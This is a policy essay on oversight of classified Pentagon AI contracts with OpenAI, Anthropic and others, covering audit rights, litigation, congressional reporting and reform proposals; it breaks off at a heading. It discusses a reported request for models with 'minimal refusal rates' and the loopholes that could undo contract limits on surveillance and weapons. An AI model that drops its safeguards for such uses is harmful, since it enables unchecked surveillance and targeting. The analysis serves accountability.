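In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI what DefenseScoop described as a $200 million prototype other transaction agreement. Other transaction agreements cover defense research or prototypes and fall outside most ordinary procurement rules. By mid-July Anthropic, Google and xAI also had deals worth up to $200 million each, according to Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI*.

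An ordinary federal contract comes with a long set of standard terms. In an other transaction agreement, officials instead write whatever terms they think the government needs, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. This flexibility attracts companies that would otherwise avoid defense work, and it allows unusual clauses, including limits on how the military uses a model. It also means that outsiders can't assume any of the standard terms apply.

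The government's audit rights depend on the type of agreement. In ordinary defense contracting, the Pentagon's audit agency can subpoena a contractor's records, and most negotiated contracts must also open those records to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, under the procurement statute on govinfo. Even a contract for commercial products normally gives GAO this access, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022). For other transaction agreements for prototypes, the law on govinfo requires a GAO clause only when total payments exceed $5 million. It also exempts any company that signed no other agreement with government audit access in the previous year. This exemption is presumably meant to spare newcomers, but in AI a newcomer to defense work can be one of the most important suppliers. Jack Poulson, a journalist who has criticized the "crumbling public transparency" of these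 agreements, reports a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command. A prototype agreement of that size would not need a GAO clause.

The public data are also poor. HigherGov, a commercial database of procurement records, lists the potential value of OpenAI's $200 million agreement as $1,999,999, perhaps because it counts only money already committed. GAO found that the department doesn't track the information it needs to tell whether these agreements work as intended. Another statute, 10 U.S.C. 4021, lets the department withhold companies' proposals and confidential business plans from records requests for five years.

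Auditors use audit rights mainly to check costs, such as whether a company billed for engineers it never sent. Even with full audit rights, they would be unlikely to discover that an official had used the model to track Americans, because the evidence would be on the government's own network.

### What the released papers show

The Intercept obtained the contract papers through its lawsuit. Biddle reports that all four 2025 agreements provide for sharing information in both directions, in addition to the sale of software. The companies may receive test data and briefings on military missions. In return, they comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future products.

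A contract amendment dated February 27, 2026 places OpenAI engineers inside the military to help officials set up and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. The Pentagon blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might require the engineers to report misuse or might limit what they can look at. Biddle found no such section in the released Google and xAI documents, though the government had not yet handed over those covering the companies' classified work.

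*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version labelled P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines users' requests. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that it rejected the refusal wording and that the released document was an early draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

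OpenAI may well be right, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But the request excluded drafts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. If the government's lawyer could not immediately tell which text was in force, a legislator or inspector working from the department's copy would have the same trouble.

Agencies can have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A bomb disposal unit, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. But a refusal is one of the few ways a company's limit can take effect at the moment of use, before a lawyer or engineer has seen the request. A promise to minimize refusals could therefore quietly undo limits elsewhere in the contract.

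The eight-company agreements of May 2026 are the least documented, because the announcement is the only public text. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms OpenAI had, but outsiders can't tell whether Google or SpaceX accepted those terms or got weaker ones.

### OpenAI's clauses one by one

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main limits on classified use. The company published it on February 28 and added language on March 2. The officials using the system and the company's cleared staff are best placed to notice a breach of nearly every clause. They can report classified details only to cleared superiors, the contracting officer (the official who manages the agreement) or official watchdogs.

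The agreement starts by broadly permitting use of the system "for all lawful purposes". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already accepted similar terms for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, after months of worrying about how its employees would react. By then, such terms were department policy. LexBlog describes a January 2026 memorandum under which companies' usage policies should add no limits beyond those in statute.

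A clause like this is hard to breach. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by the commentator inrearkansas, points out that a use that is only arguably illegal does not breach it, and that courts have settled very little of national security law. An engineer who doubts that a use is legal can ask the contracting officer for its legal basis, but if the officer cites a classified legal opinion, the engineer may have no way to read it. The government's interpretation then stands unless a court rejects it.

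A March amendment strengthened the limit on surveillance. The February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons, who are mainly citizens and permanent residents. Under the amendment, the department may not let the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and it accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Covering such data is a real gain because agencies can buy phone location records from data brokers without a warrant.

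The weak point is the caveat about intention, which a former Pentagon official described to The Intercept (2026) as "the get out of jail free card". Suppose an analyst uploads purchased location records and asks the model to list every phone that visited a certain building. A company engineer who sees the request can't tell whether the phones belong to Americans, or whether the analyst was looking for a foreign agent and collected Americans' data by accident. The analyst's orders would probably settle this, but the department holds them. If the engineer complains and the department replies that the collection was incidental, OpenAI has no breach to act on.

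OpenAI also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The new contract language it quotes does not include this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he doesn't believe the promise is in the contract, since it would keep the tools away from analysts working on the war with Iran. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) If the promise is binding, it is one of the easier ones to check, because it depends on which agency a user works for.

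The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's public position. The company's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract says the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The same condition applies to other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's staff might see the model ranking targets, but they would not normally see whether the officer studied the footage before approving them. Someone in the operations room could see that and report it up the chain of command or to an inspector general, but OpenAI might never hear of it.

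A later administration could relax the surveillance and weapons rules that OpenAI's contract refers to. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws "as they exist today", so a looser policy would not loosen the agreement. The published language only partly supports this. It gives a date for one document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and otherwise refers to "applicable" law and directives, which could easily mean whatever applies at the time. An unpublished part of the contract may fix the rules more clearly. Unlike a public change of policy, a classified one would be known only to insiders, and the company and the government would then have to argue over which version binds them.

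Cloud-only deployment is a firmer limit. OpenAI's models run on servers, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone, and the company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models that run on edge devices. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a model that chooses targets on a server and sends the list to weapons in the field. To break the limit, the military would need a copy of the model and probably OpenAI's engineering help, which the company could refuse without going to court. However, OpenAI would also need to know how many copies exist on the classified servers.

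OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards that run alongside the model. These include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. OpenAI would be the first to notice an attempt to switch them off, and it could block a use immediately and argue about it later, which is faster than any other remedy in the agreement. However, a classifier can detect a request to match faces in a crowd but cannot determine whether a court has approved the search. On an isolated network, OpenAI also depends on the government to let its cleared staff see the results and install updates.

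Those cleared staff are the company's best source of information. OpenAI promises engineers on site and safety researchers "in the loop", but it has not published how many there are, which records they can open, or whether they can stop anything. The engineers' main job is to make the system useful to the officials around them, which makes it awkward to report those officials. They may also be unable to brief their own chief executive. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

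OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract". But ordinary federal contracts generally require a company to keep working while a dispute is pending. Other transaction agreements can differ, though OpenAI has not published its termination clause. Termination would also end every legitimate use, so a company would hesitate to threaten it over one doubtful search.

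### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's account. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in defense work.

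The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This worry has substance because Anthropic trains some limits into the model itself, and a commander can't easily remove them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a broader complaint on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His description is hard to reconcile with the court's account, in which only two prohibitions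 remained.

Anthropic maintains that Claude is not ready for safe use in either of the forbidden roles, according to the opening of the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. It also argues on legal grounds that Congress wrote the supply-chain law for hostile foreign actors and that the department used it to punish the company's public statements about AI safety.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one of them, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one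 to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract and not because of Anthropic's speech, which is difficult to reconcile with Lin's finding.

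Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. The National Law Review adds that even the ability to push a software update might qualify as a risk under the majority's reading.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, with support from former CIA director Leon Panetta and others (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, the full court had not announced a decision, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own defense work and that of its contractors, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government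 (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

The removal took months. Michael told Vincent in September that the Maven targeting system had switched to other models long before and that the rest would follow by the end of that month. In November he said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, which did not rule out other uses. U.S. Central Command had reportedly used the model to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. That undercuts the claim of urgent danger and shows how dependent the military had become on one supplier, which Michael himself called a mistake.

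The ruling also matters for OpenAI's agreement. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic would block functions the department "deems contractually authorized". OpenAI can reply that its contract expressly lets it run safeguards, but it could still be in much the same position as Anthropic if its classifier blocks a use the department deems authorized.

### Can companies check the government?

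Developers have the expertise that Deeks values, may have staff with security clearances on site, and can withhold a product. The public also learned much from Anthropic's refusal about what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do. OpenAI's March amendment is evidence that a company can win better wording, at least when the department wants a deal.

AI companies have less leverage than they appear to. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, one day after Anthropic refused. The refusal therefore changed the Pentagon's supplier but did not settle what any supplier's model may do. Eight companies are now approved for classified networks, so each is easier to replace. Using several suppliers is sensible for the military, but it weakens each company's bargaining power.

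Anthropic estimates that objecting has cost it billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, although no court has confirmed the figure. It could absorb the losses because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller firm that depends on defense work might not survive the same treatment. Even if the courts decide that Hegseth acted lawfully and without any wish to retaliate, a company considering an objection will notice what happened to Anthropic.

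Companies also have an incentive not to report their own failures. A developer might report an official who misuses its model but not disclose that the model mistakes trucks for launchers. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that developers have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly objects to industry leaders shaping the testing and oversight of technology they profit from.

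The hardest objection for the companies to answer is that they lack a democratic mandate. Nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, and an executive who can halt a military operation has a power that most democracies reserve for officials. Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that any seller may decline to sell, and that a limit agreed before deployment is different from a veto in the middle of a battle. I would make it much easier for companies to disclose how their systems are used, without giving them any more control over that use.

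 The mandate objection has little force against a company that reports what it saw to public overseers and leaves the decision to them.

### Terms a stronger contract could add

An audit clause could cover use as well as cost. It would name a cleared auditor from outside the program and give that person the right to see records of how officials used the model, which safeguards were active, and who changed them. The law on prototype agreements lets officials write their own terms, so they could include this clause in a contract of any value, including one with a first-time supplier. In the launcher program, the auditor could use the number of alerts and the time analysts spent on each to check whether human confirmation had become a formality, as two seconds per alert would suggest.

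A duty to report incidents would settle in advance whom people may tell. A contract might give each side 72 hours to report a suspected breach, a disabled safeguard or a serious model error to the contracting officer and to a named watchdog outside the program. The duty should bind the company as well as the department, given Khlaaf's point about self-reporting. The main difficulty is defining an incident. If only a confirmed breach counts, either side can avoid reporting by never finishing its inquiry. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, so Congress may impose some version of this duty anyway.

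A security-cleared dispute panel would give the parties an option other than staying silent or ending the contract. Each side could choose one member, and those two could choose a third, perhaps a retired judge. The panel would read the classified evidence and decide what the contract means, and it could suspend one disputed use while other work continued. The working group that OpenAI announced in March is no substitute, because its planned members come only from the companies and the department.

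The Pentagon would object that a panel might interfere with operations. The contract could address this concern by letting the secretary override a suspension in writing, with a copy to the named watchdog. The military would keep command, and the written override would record who chose to go ahead. A contract probably can't take away the secretary's statutory power to designate a supplier as a risk. Congress would have to amend the supply-chain law to protect a company that invokes an agreed limit in good faith.

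The parties could agree to publish the non-sensitive clauses when they sign, including the limits on use, the termination terms and any clause that fixes the applicable law as of a given date. OpenAI has already published its surveillance and weapons clauses, which makes it hard to argue that such wording is too dangerous to release. A signed public text would also have quickly settled the argument over "minimal refusal rates".

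## Reporting to Congress

Congress funds the Pentagon's AI agreements and can require information about secret work by statute, regardless of the contract's terms. Several laws already require the executive branch to report classified activity. The older ones apply to legal categories, such as covert action or special access programs, and the use of AI does not trigger any of them. Whether legislators hear about a partnership therefore depends mostly on which agency runs it and how that agency has categorized it.

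### Intelligence and covert action

The broadest reporting duty requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. A companion provision puts the same duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved, and requires them to report significant intelligence failures as well. The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and what officials did to correct it. Under the U.S. Code, an agency does not need the committees' approval before it starts an intelligence activity.

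Congress left the terms "significant" and "intelligence activities" largely undefined. The U.S. Code (2015) specifies only that intelligence activities include covert action and financial intelligence. If the NSA starts using a new model to choose which intercepted calls its analysts hear first, one agency lawyer could reasonably call that a significant activity and another could call it a software upgrade. The agency would automatically notify the committees only in the first case.

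The rules for covert action are much stricter. A covert action is an operation to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the U.S. government intends to hide its role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to sign a written finding before the operation begins, stating that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the President may approve the operation before there is a written finding, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute. No agency may spend money on the operation until the finding exists.

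The President normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may instead report it to only eight members of Congress: the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the two party leaders in the Senate. The President must give written reasons for limiting access, and the other committee members get a general description. After 180 days, the President must either show the finding to the full committees or explain in writing why the restriction has to continue.

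Congress put the core of the present rules into law in 1991, after looser arrangements had failed. Observers described early notifications as oral and often cursory, and only committee leaders and one or two senior aides received them (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In 1986 the Senate committee's leaders got the CIA director, William Casey, to promise advance notice whenever an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment. The agreement reportedly came several months after President Reagan had secretly approved missile transfers to Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The committees learned of the Iran finding only when the affair became public.

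An AI partnership can be part of a covert action without appearing in the finding. The finding must name each agency that takes a significant part and disclose whether outsiders will help, but the second requirement exempts government contractors, including AI developers under contract. If the CIA adds a targeting model to an operation that the President has already approved, it must notify the committees only when the addition is a significant change or undertaking. Of the factors the law lists for judging this, a significant risk of loss of life fits best.

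The bigger gap for AI is that the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. Most Pentagon targeting tools will fall under that exclusion, so the President doesn't have to sign a finding before the military uses them.

### Special access programs and secret budgets

The Pentagon's closest equivalent concerns special access programs. The department may not start one until it has notified the defense committees (Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber) and waited 30 days, according to the statute on govinfo. The statute also provides for yearly reports on each program's purpose, milestones and cost, and a justification for each new program. The secretary may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information, and the reasons for omitting it, to the chairman and senior minority member of each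 committee. This waiver does not cover the 30-day wait.

According to a note in the official code, the requirement for the yearly reports ended on December 31, 2021, under a law that set an expiry date for many reports to Congress. The Pentagon may still send them by custom or under another provision, but a legislator could not rely on this section to demand them.

Similar rules apply to programs under a lighter set of restrictions, called alternative compensatory control measures. According to the text on govinfo, these also carry a 30-day wait, though the secretary can make exceptions. Congress set a tougher rule for parts of the government that the other special access laws don't cover. Those bodies may not spend any money on a special access program until they have briefed congressional leaders, according to govinfo.

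Most AI on classified networks does not need a special access program, so a company can install a chatbot on SIPRNet without the 30-day notice to Congress that such a program requires. The eight agreements of May 2026 probably did not require notice either, unless some of the work belongs to a program that the Pentagon has not acknowledged.

A partnership is harder to keep out of the budget. The President requests money for secret programs in classified documents, and the committees respond with classified annexes to the defense and intelligence bills. These annexes set amounts and give instructions. Members outside the committees can usually arrange to read an annex in a secure room, but without most of the staff who would explain it to them. Budget reporting also lacks detail, so a $2 million model license could easily go unnoticed in a $900 million line for image analysis.

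Committees can also withhold money until they get an answer. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 limits spending on a Pentagon project to connect sensors and commanders across the services until the secretary supplies a framework for measuring its progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A committee could similarly withhold money for the launcher model until it receives the model's error rates.

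### What Congress has to ask for

Beyond these channels, legislators mostly have to request information. Members of Congress can receive classified information by virtue of their office, without a security clearance, but their staff need one. A committee can hold a closed hearing, and it can subpoena documents that officials or a company refuse to hand over. The majority party generally controls the subpoena power.

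Congressional subpoenas to the executive branch can take years to produce testimony. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and heard him in June 2021. A company can't claim executive privilege, but the government can sue to stop it from complying. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for its help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, and the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate. An AI developer with a classified contract could likewise be willing to answer Congress but have to wait for a court to decide whether it may.

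GAO has a statutory right to agency records, and it has auditors with clearances for secret weapons programs. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. GAO could therefore audit a targeting model at the Pentagon more easily than the same model at the CIA.

Congress gets some of its information about frontier models from companies that choose to brief it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement". Such briefings help legislators understand what a model can do, but they don't show how an agency is using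 it.

In February, Common Cause (2026) and two other groups asked Congress to have the Pentagon report regularly on the AI capabilities it has deployed in classified systems, the usage policies that apply, and how it checks compliance with the Constitution's limits on searches and its own weapons policy. Their request implies that no general report of this kind existed, at least publicly.

### AI duties in the defense authorization acts

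Congress has created narrower AI reporting duties through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Several concern Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2024 act requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The 2026 act also requires the department to send written notice within 30 days whenever it waives the directive's requirements. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and it must identify the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver will last.

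The waiver notice is the best designed of these duties, because it has a definite trigger and a short deadline, and most of it can circulate freely. But it covers only weapons under the directive, so it doesn't apply to a model that recommends targets for a human analyst to confirm, which is not an autonomous weapon. The duty also depends on the directive having requirements to waive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive. If the new version drops the review that weapons now go through, the notices will stop, and the committees would get one briefing about the change.

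The 2026 act also requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess all major AI systems by January 2028. It requires briefings to the defense committees within 30 days of important milestones. A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. The definition would cover a widely used office chatbot but not a system used only by a targeting unit of 60 analysts.

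The 2026 act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials, which must report by January 31, 2027 on how the department would evaluate and govern systems approaching AGI. The act gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. The deadline for setting it up was April 1, 2026, but by the end of June Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, the act's intelligence provisions call for guidance and testing policies but do not require regular reports on AI use.

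The 2027 act was unfinished in early December 2026, but negotiators expected to release the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The House had passed its own version in July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). That version would set up a Pentagon program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* notes that the draft protected people who report problems but was otherwise vague. The House Armed Services Committee also wanted to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This change would bring a tool like the launcher model under the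 directive.

The Senate committee's more specific version would require autonomous weapons and related military AI to record target selection data and logic, and it would set up a repository of failures and near misses. These records could matter more to Congress than another report would, because a committee can only subpoena evidence that exists. But the repository would be inside the Pentagon, so the committees would still need a right to read it.

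Congress also removes reporting duties. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a proposal to cut about 40 of them. It also lists a proposal to apply the same public reporting rules to other transaction agreements as to ordinary contracts, which would fix some of the poor data on the Pentagon's AI deals.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress put nuclear technology, then secret, under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives specifically to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that intelligence law later adopted, and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee could also send bills to both chambers, a power that joint committees almost never have,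 and officials who lost an argument there could not take it to a more sympathetic committee.

The committee also had a permanent, cleared staff who could follow the subject from one Congress to the next, so it could question the commission's experts on more equal terms. Some of its hearings were public. In its 1957 hearings on radioactive fallout, scientists disagreed about the health effects of a weapons program whose designs stayed classified.

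Critics charged that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to promote what it was supposed to oversee, and much evidence supports them. Senator Brien McMahon, its chairman, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. Two other members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, gave their names to the 1957 law that limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1962. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal subtitled their 1963 book about the committee *The Integration of Powers*. In 1974 Congress separated the commission's regulatory work from its development work, and in 1977 it abolished the committee and divided its responsibilities among ordinary committees.

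Several members of the atomic committee came from states with large atomic facilities, including New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, so growth in the program brought jobs to their voters. The committee also shaped the program it was judging, so a failure at the commission was partly its own. Either could explain why members promoted the program, so this history does not show that expertise turned them into promoters. A new committee could have similar staff and the same right to information without a role in building the program.

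### A joint committee on AI

In an essay for Just Security, Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. She describes it as an in-house think tank, which would make it much weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made this kind of proposal politically feasible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They take control, and gain subpoena power, when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, preferred a bipartisan joint House-Senate committee that would complement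 the existing committees and leave legislative work to them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*.

Hickenlooper's letter also promotes the committee as a way for Democrats to win Americans' trust, which is a poor basis for overseeing secret programs. The public can't see the evidence, so it has to rely on members of both parties agreeing about what they saw. A Republican administration would also have an easy excuse to withhold documents from a committee that Democrats had advertised as an election asset.

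Existing committees are reluctant to give up jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were also lobbying against a select committee. Chuck Schumer beat Van Hollen on December 1 without taking a position. Three days later, senators still had not decided whether to create a committee, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

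A committee with expert staff and no power over bills would avoid most of this fight and would be less likely to develop a stake in the program, as the atomic committee did. But it would need a legal right to information from the start, because agencies have little reason to confide in a body that controls neither their budgets nor their legal powers.

Some advocates worry more about Congress's own secrecy. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticize the nine private forums on AI that Schumer organized in 2023, for which the Senate released no comprehensive record. Those forums covered AI policy in general, whereas some facts about the launcher model must be discussed in private. A joint committee could follow the example of the 1957 fallout hearings and keep only the classified details private.

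The new Democratic majority can investigate sooner than it can legislate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support, and President Trump can veto the result. Committees can issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's approval. The plans that Lau and colleagues describe include inquiries into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. But most of the promises that *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) recorded in the last week of November concerned the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China, and inquiries into classified military AI will have to compete for the same investigators.

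A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to respond quickly to incidents by drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. This approach may be faster than a committee inquiry, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

### A statute on the covert action model

Deeks also suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modeled on the covert action law. The President or a senior official would have to sign a written decision before an agency used a high-risk system. The committees would receive the decision in advance and later hear about significant changes and failures. If Congress can't agree on such a law, Deeks suggests that it at least require reports on how agencies use AI. She points to existing reports on offensive cyber operations and to the War Powers reports that the President must submit within 48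 hours of sending forces into hostilities.

The obvious objection is that presidential approval would be too slow. Covert action findings are occasional, while a developer may update a model every month. A President who had to approve each update would either delay the work or sign without reading. The statute could avoid this by letting the President approve a type of system for a stated use, and requiring a new notice only when officials change that use, move the system to different conditions, or remove a human check. The covert action law's 48-hour emergency rule could also apply.

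Another objection is that telling more people makes leaks more likely. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages of hydrogen bomb secrets on an overnight train. The pages came from a history that the atomic committee's staff had prepared and asked him to check. Congress could limit the most sensitive notices to eight leaders, as in the covert action law, but leaders who can't consult expert staff may misread a model's accuracy figure. It would be safer to include a few cleared technical staff in even the most restricted notices.

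The definition of "high-risk" will probably decide whether the law works. If Congress copied the exclusion for traditional military activities, the statute would miss most military targeting. A threshold based on the number of users would miss small secret teams. A definition based on what a system does, such as proposing people or vehicles for attack, would cover the launcher model regardless of who ran it.

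### A targeting tool from first funding to an incident

Suppose the Army pays a company to build the launcher model as a classified tool for 60 analysts. The table shows who in Congress hears about it at each step. Deeks leaves many details of her statute open, so the last column takes those details from the covert action law.

| Step | Present law | A statute on Deeks's model |
|---|---|---|
| The Army requests the first funding | The Armed Services and Appropriations committees see the budget request, but the tool may be a small part of a larger line. | The same committees see the same request. |
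| The Army signs an agreement with the company | Congress gets no automatic notice, unless the tool is a new special access program. In that case the defense committees get notice and the Army waits 30 days. | The rule is the same, because the Army is not yet using the tool. |
| Analysts start using the tool to propose targets | Congress gets no automatic notice. The tool has too few users for the 2026 act's assessment and is not an autonomous weapon. | The responsible committees receive a signed decision before the first use and can demand its legal basis. |
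| Commanders move the tool from desert to forest | Congress gets no automatic notice. | The committees receive written notice of a significant change. |
| Commanders stop requiring an analyst to confirm each alert | If the tool is now part of an autonomous weapon and the Pentagon waives its review, the defense committees get an unclassified notice within 30 days. | The committees receive notice of the change, whether or not the Pentagon waives anything. |
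| The tool mistakes a truck for a launcher and a strike kills the driver | The defense committees hear of the strike within 48 hours if it took place outside a declared war zone, but the notice need not mention the tool. | The committees receive a report of a significant failure, including the tool's part in it. |
| A committee investigates | It has to request or subpoena the records, and it can ask GAO for an audit. | It can compare the records with the decision and notices that it already has. |

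The move to the forest is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet. A committee that knew about it could ask for a new test before anyone died. Under present law, the committee would probably first hear of the move during an investigation into a death.

If the CIA used the same tool in a covert action, existing law would already provide much of what the last column lists. The President would have to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees would have to be told about significant changes and failures. But the finding could omit the company and its model, so the committees might learn that a strike had killed the wrong man and still have to ask what had identified his truck as a launcher.

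## Inspectors general, courts and whistleblowers

A committee that wanted to know what had identified the driver's truck as a launcher could ask an inspector general to find out. Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from inside it. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA each have one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group. The Defense Department's inspector general has cleared staff, a legal right to the department's records, and the power to subpoena documents. Unlike most inspectors general, this one can also subpoena testimony from people outside the government, including a developer's engineers and executives.

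### The Pentagon's inspector general

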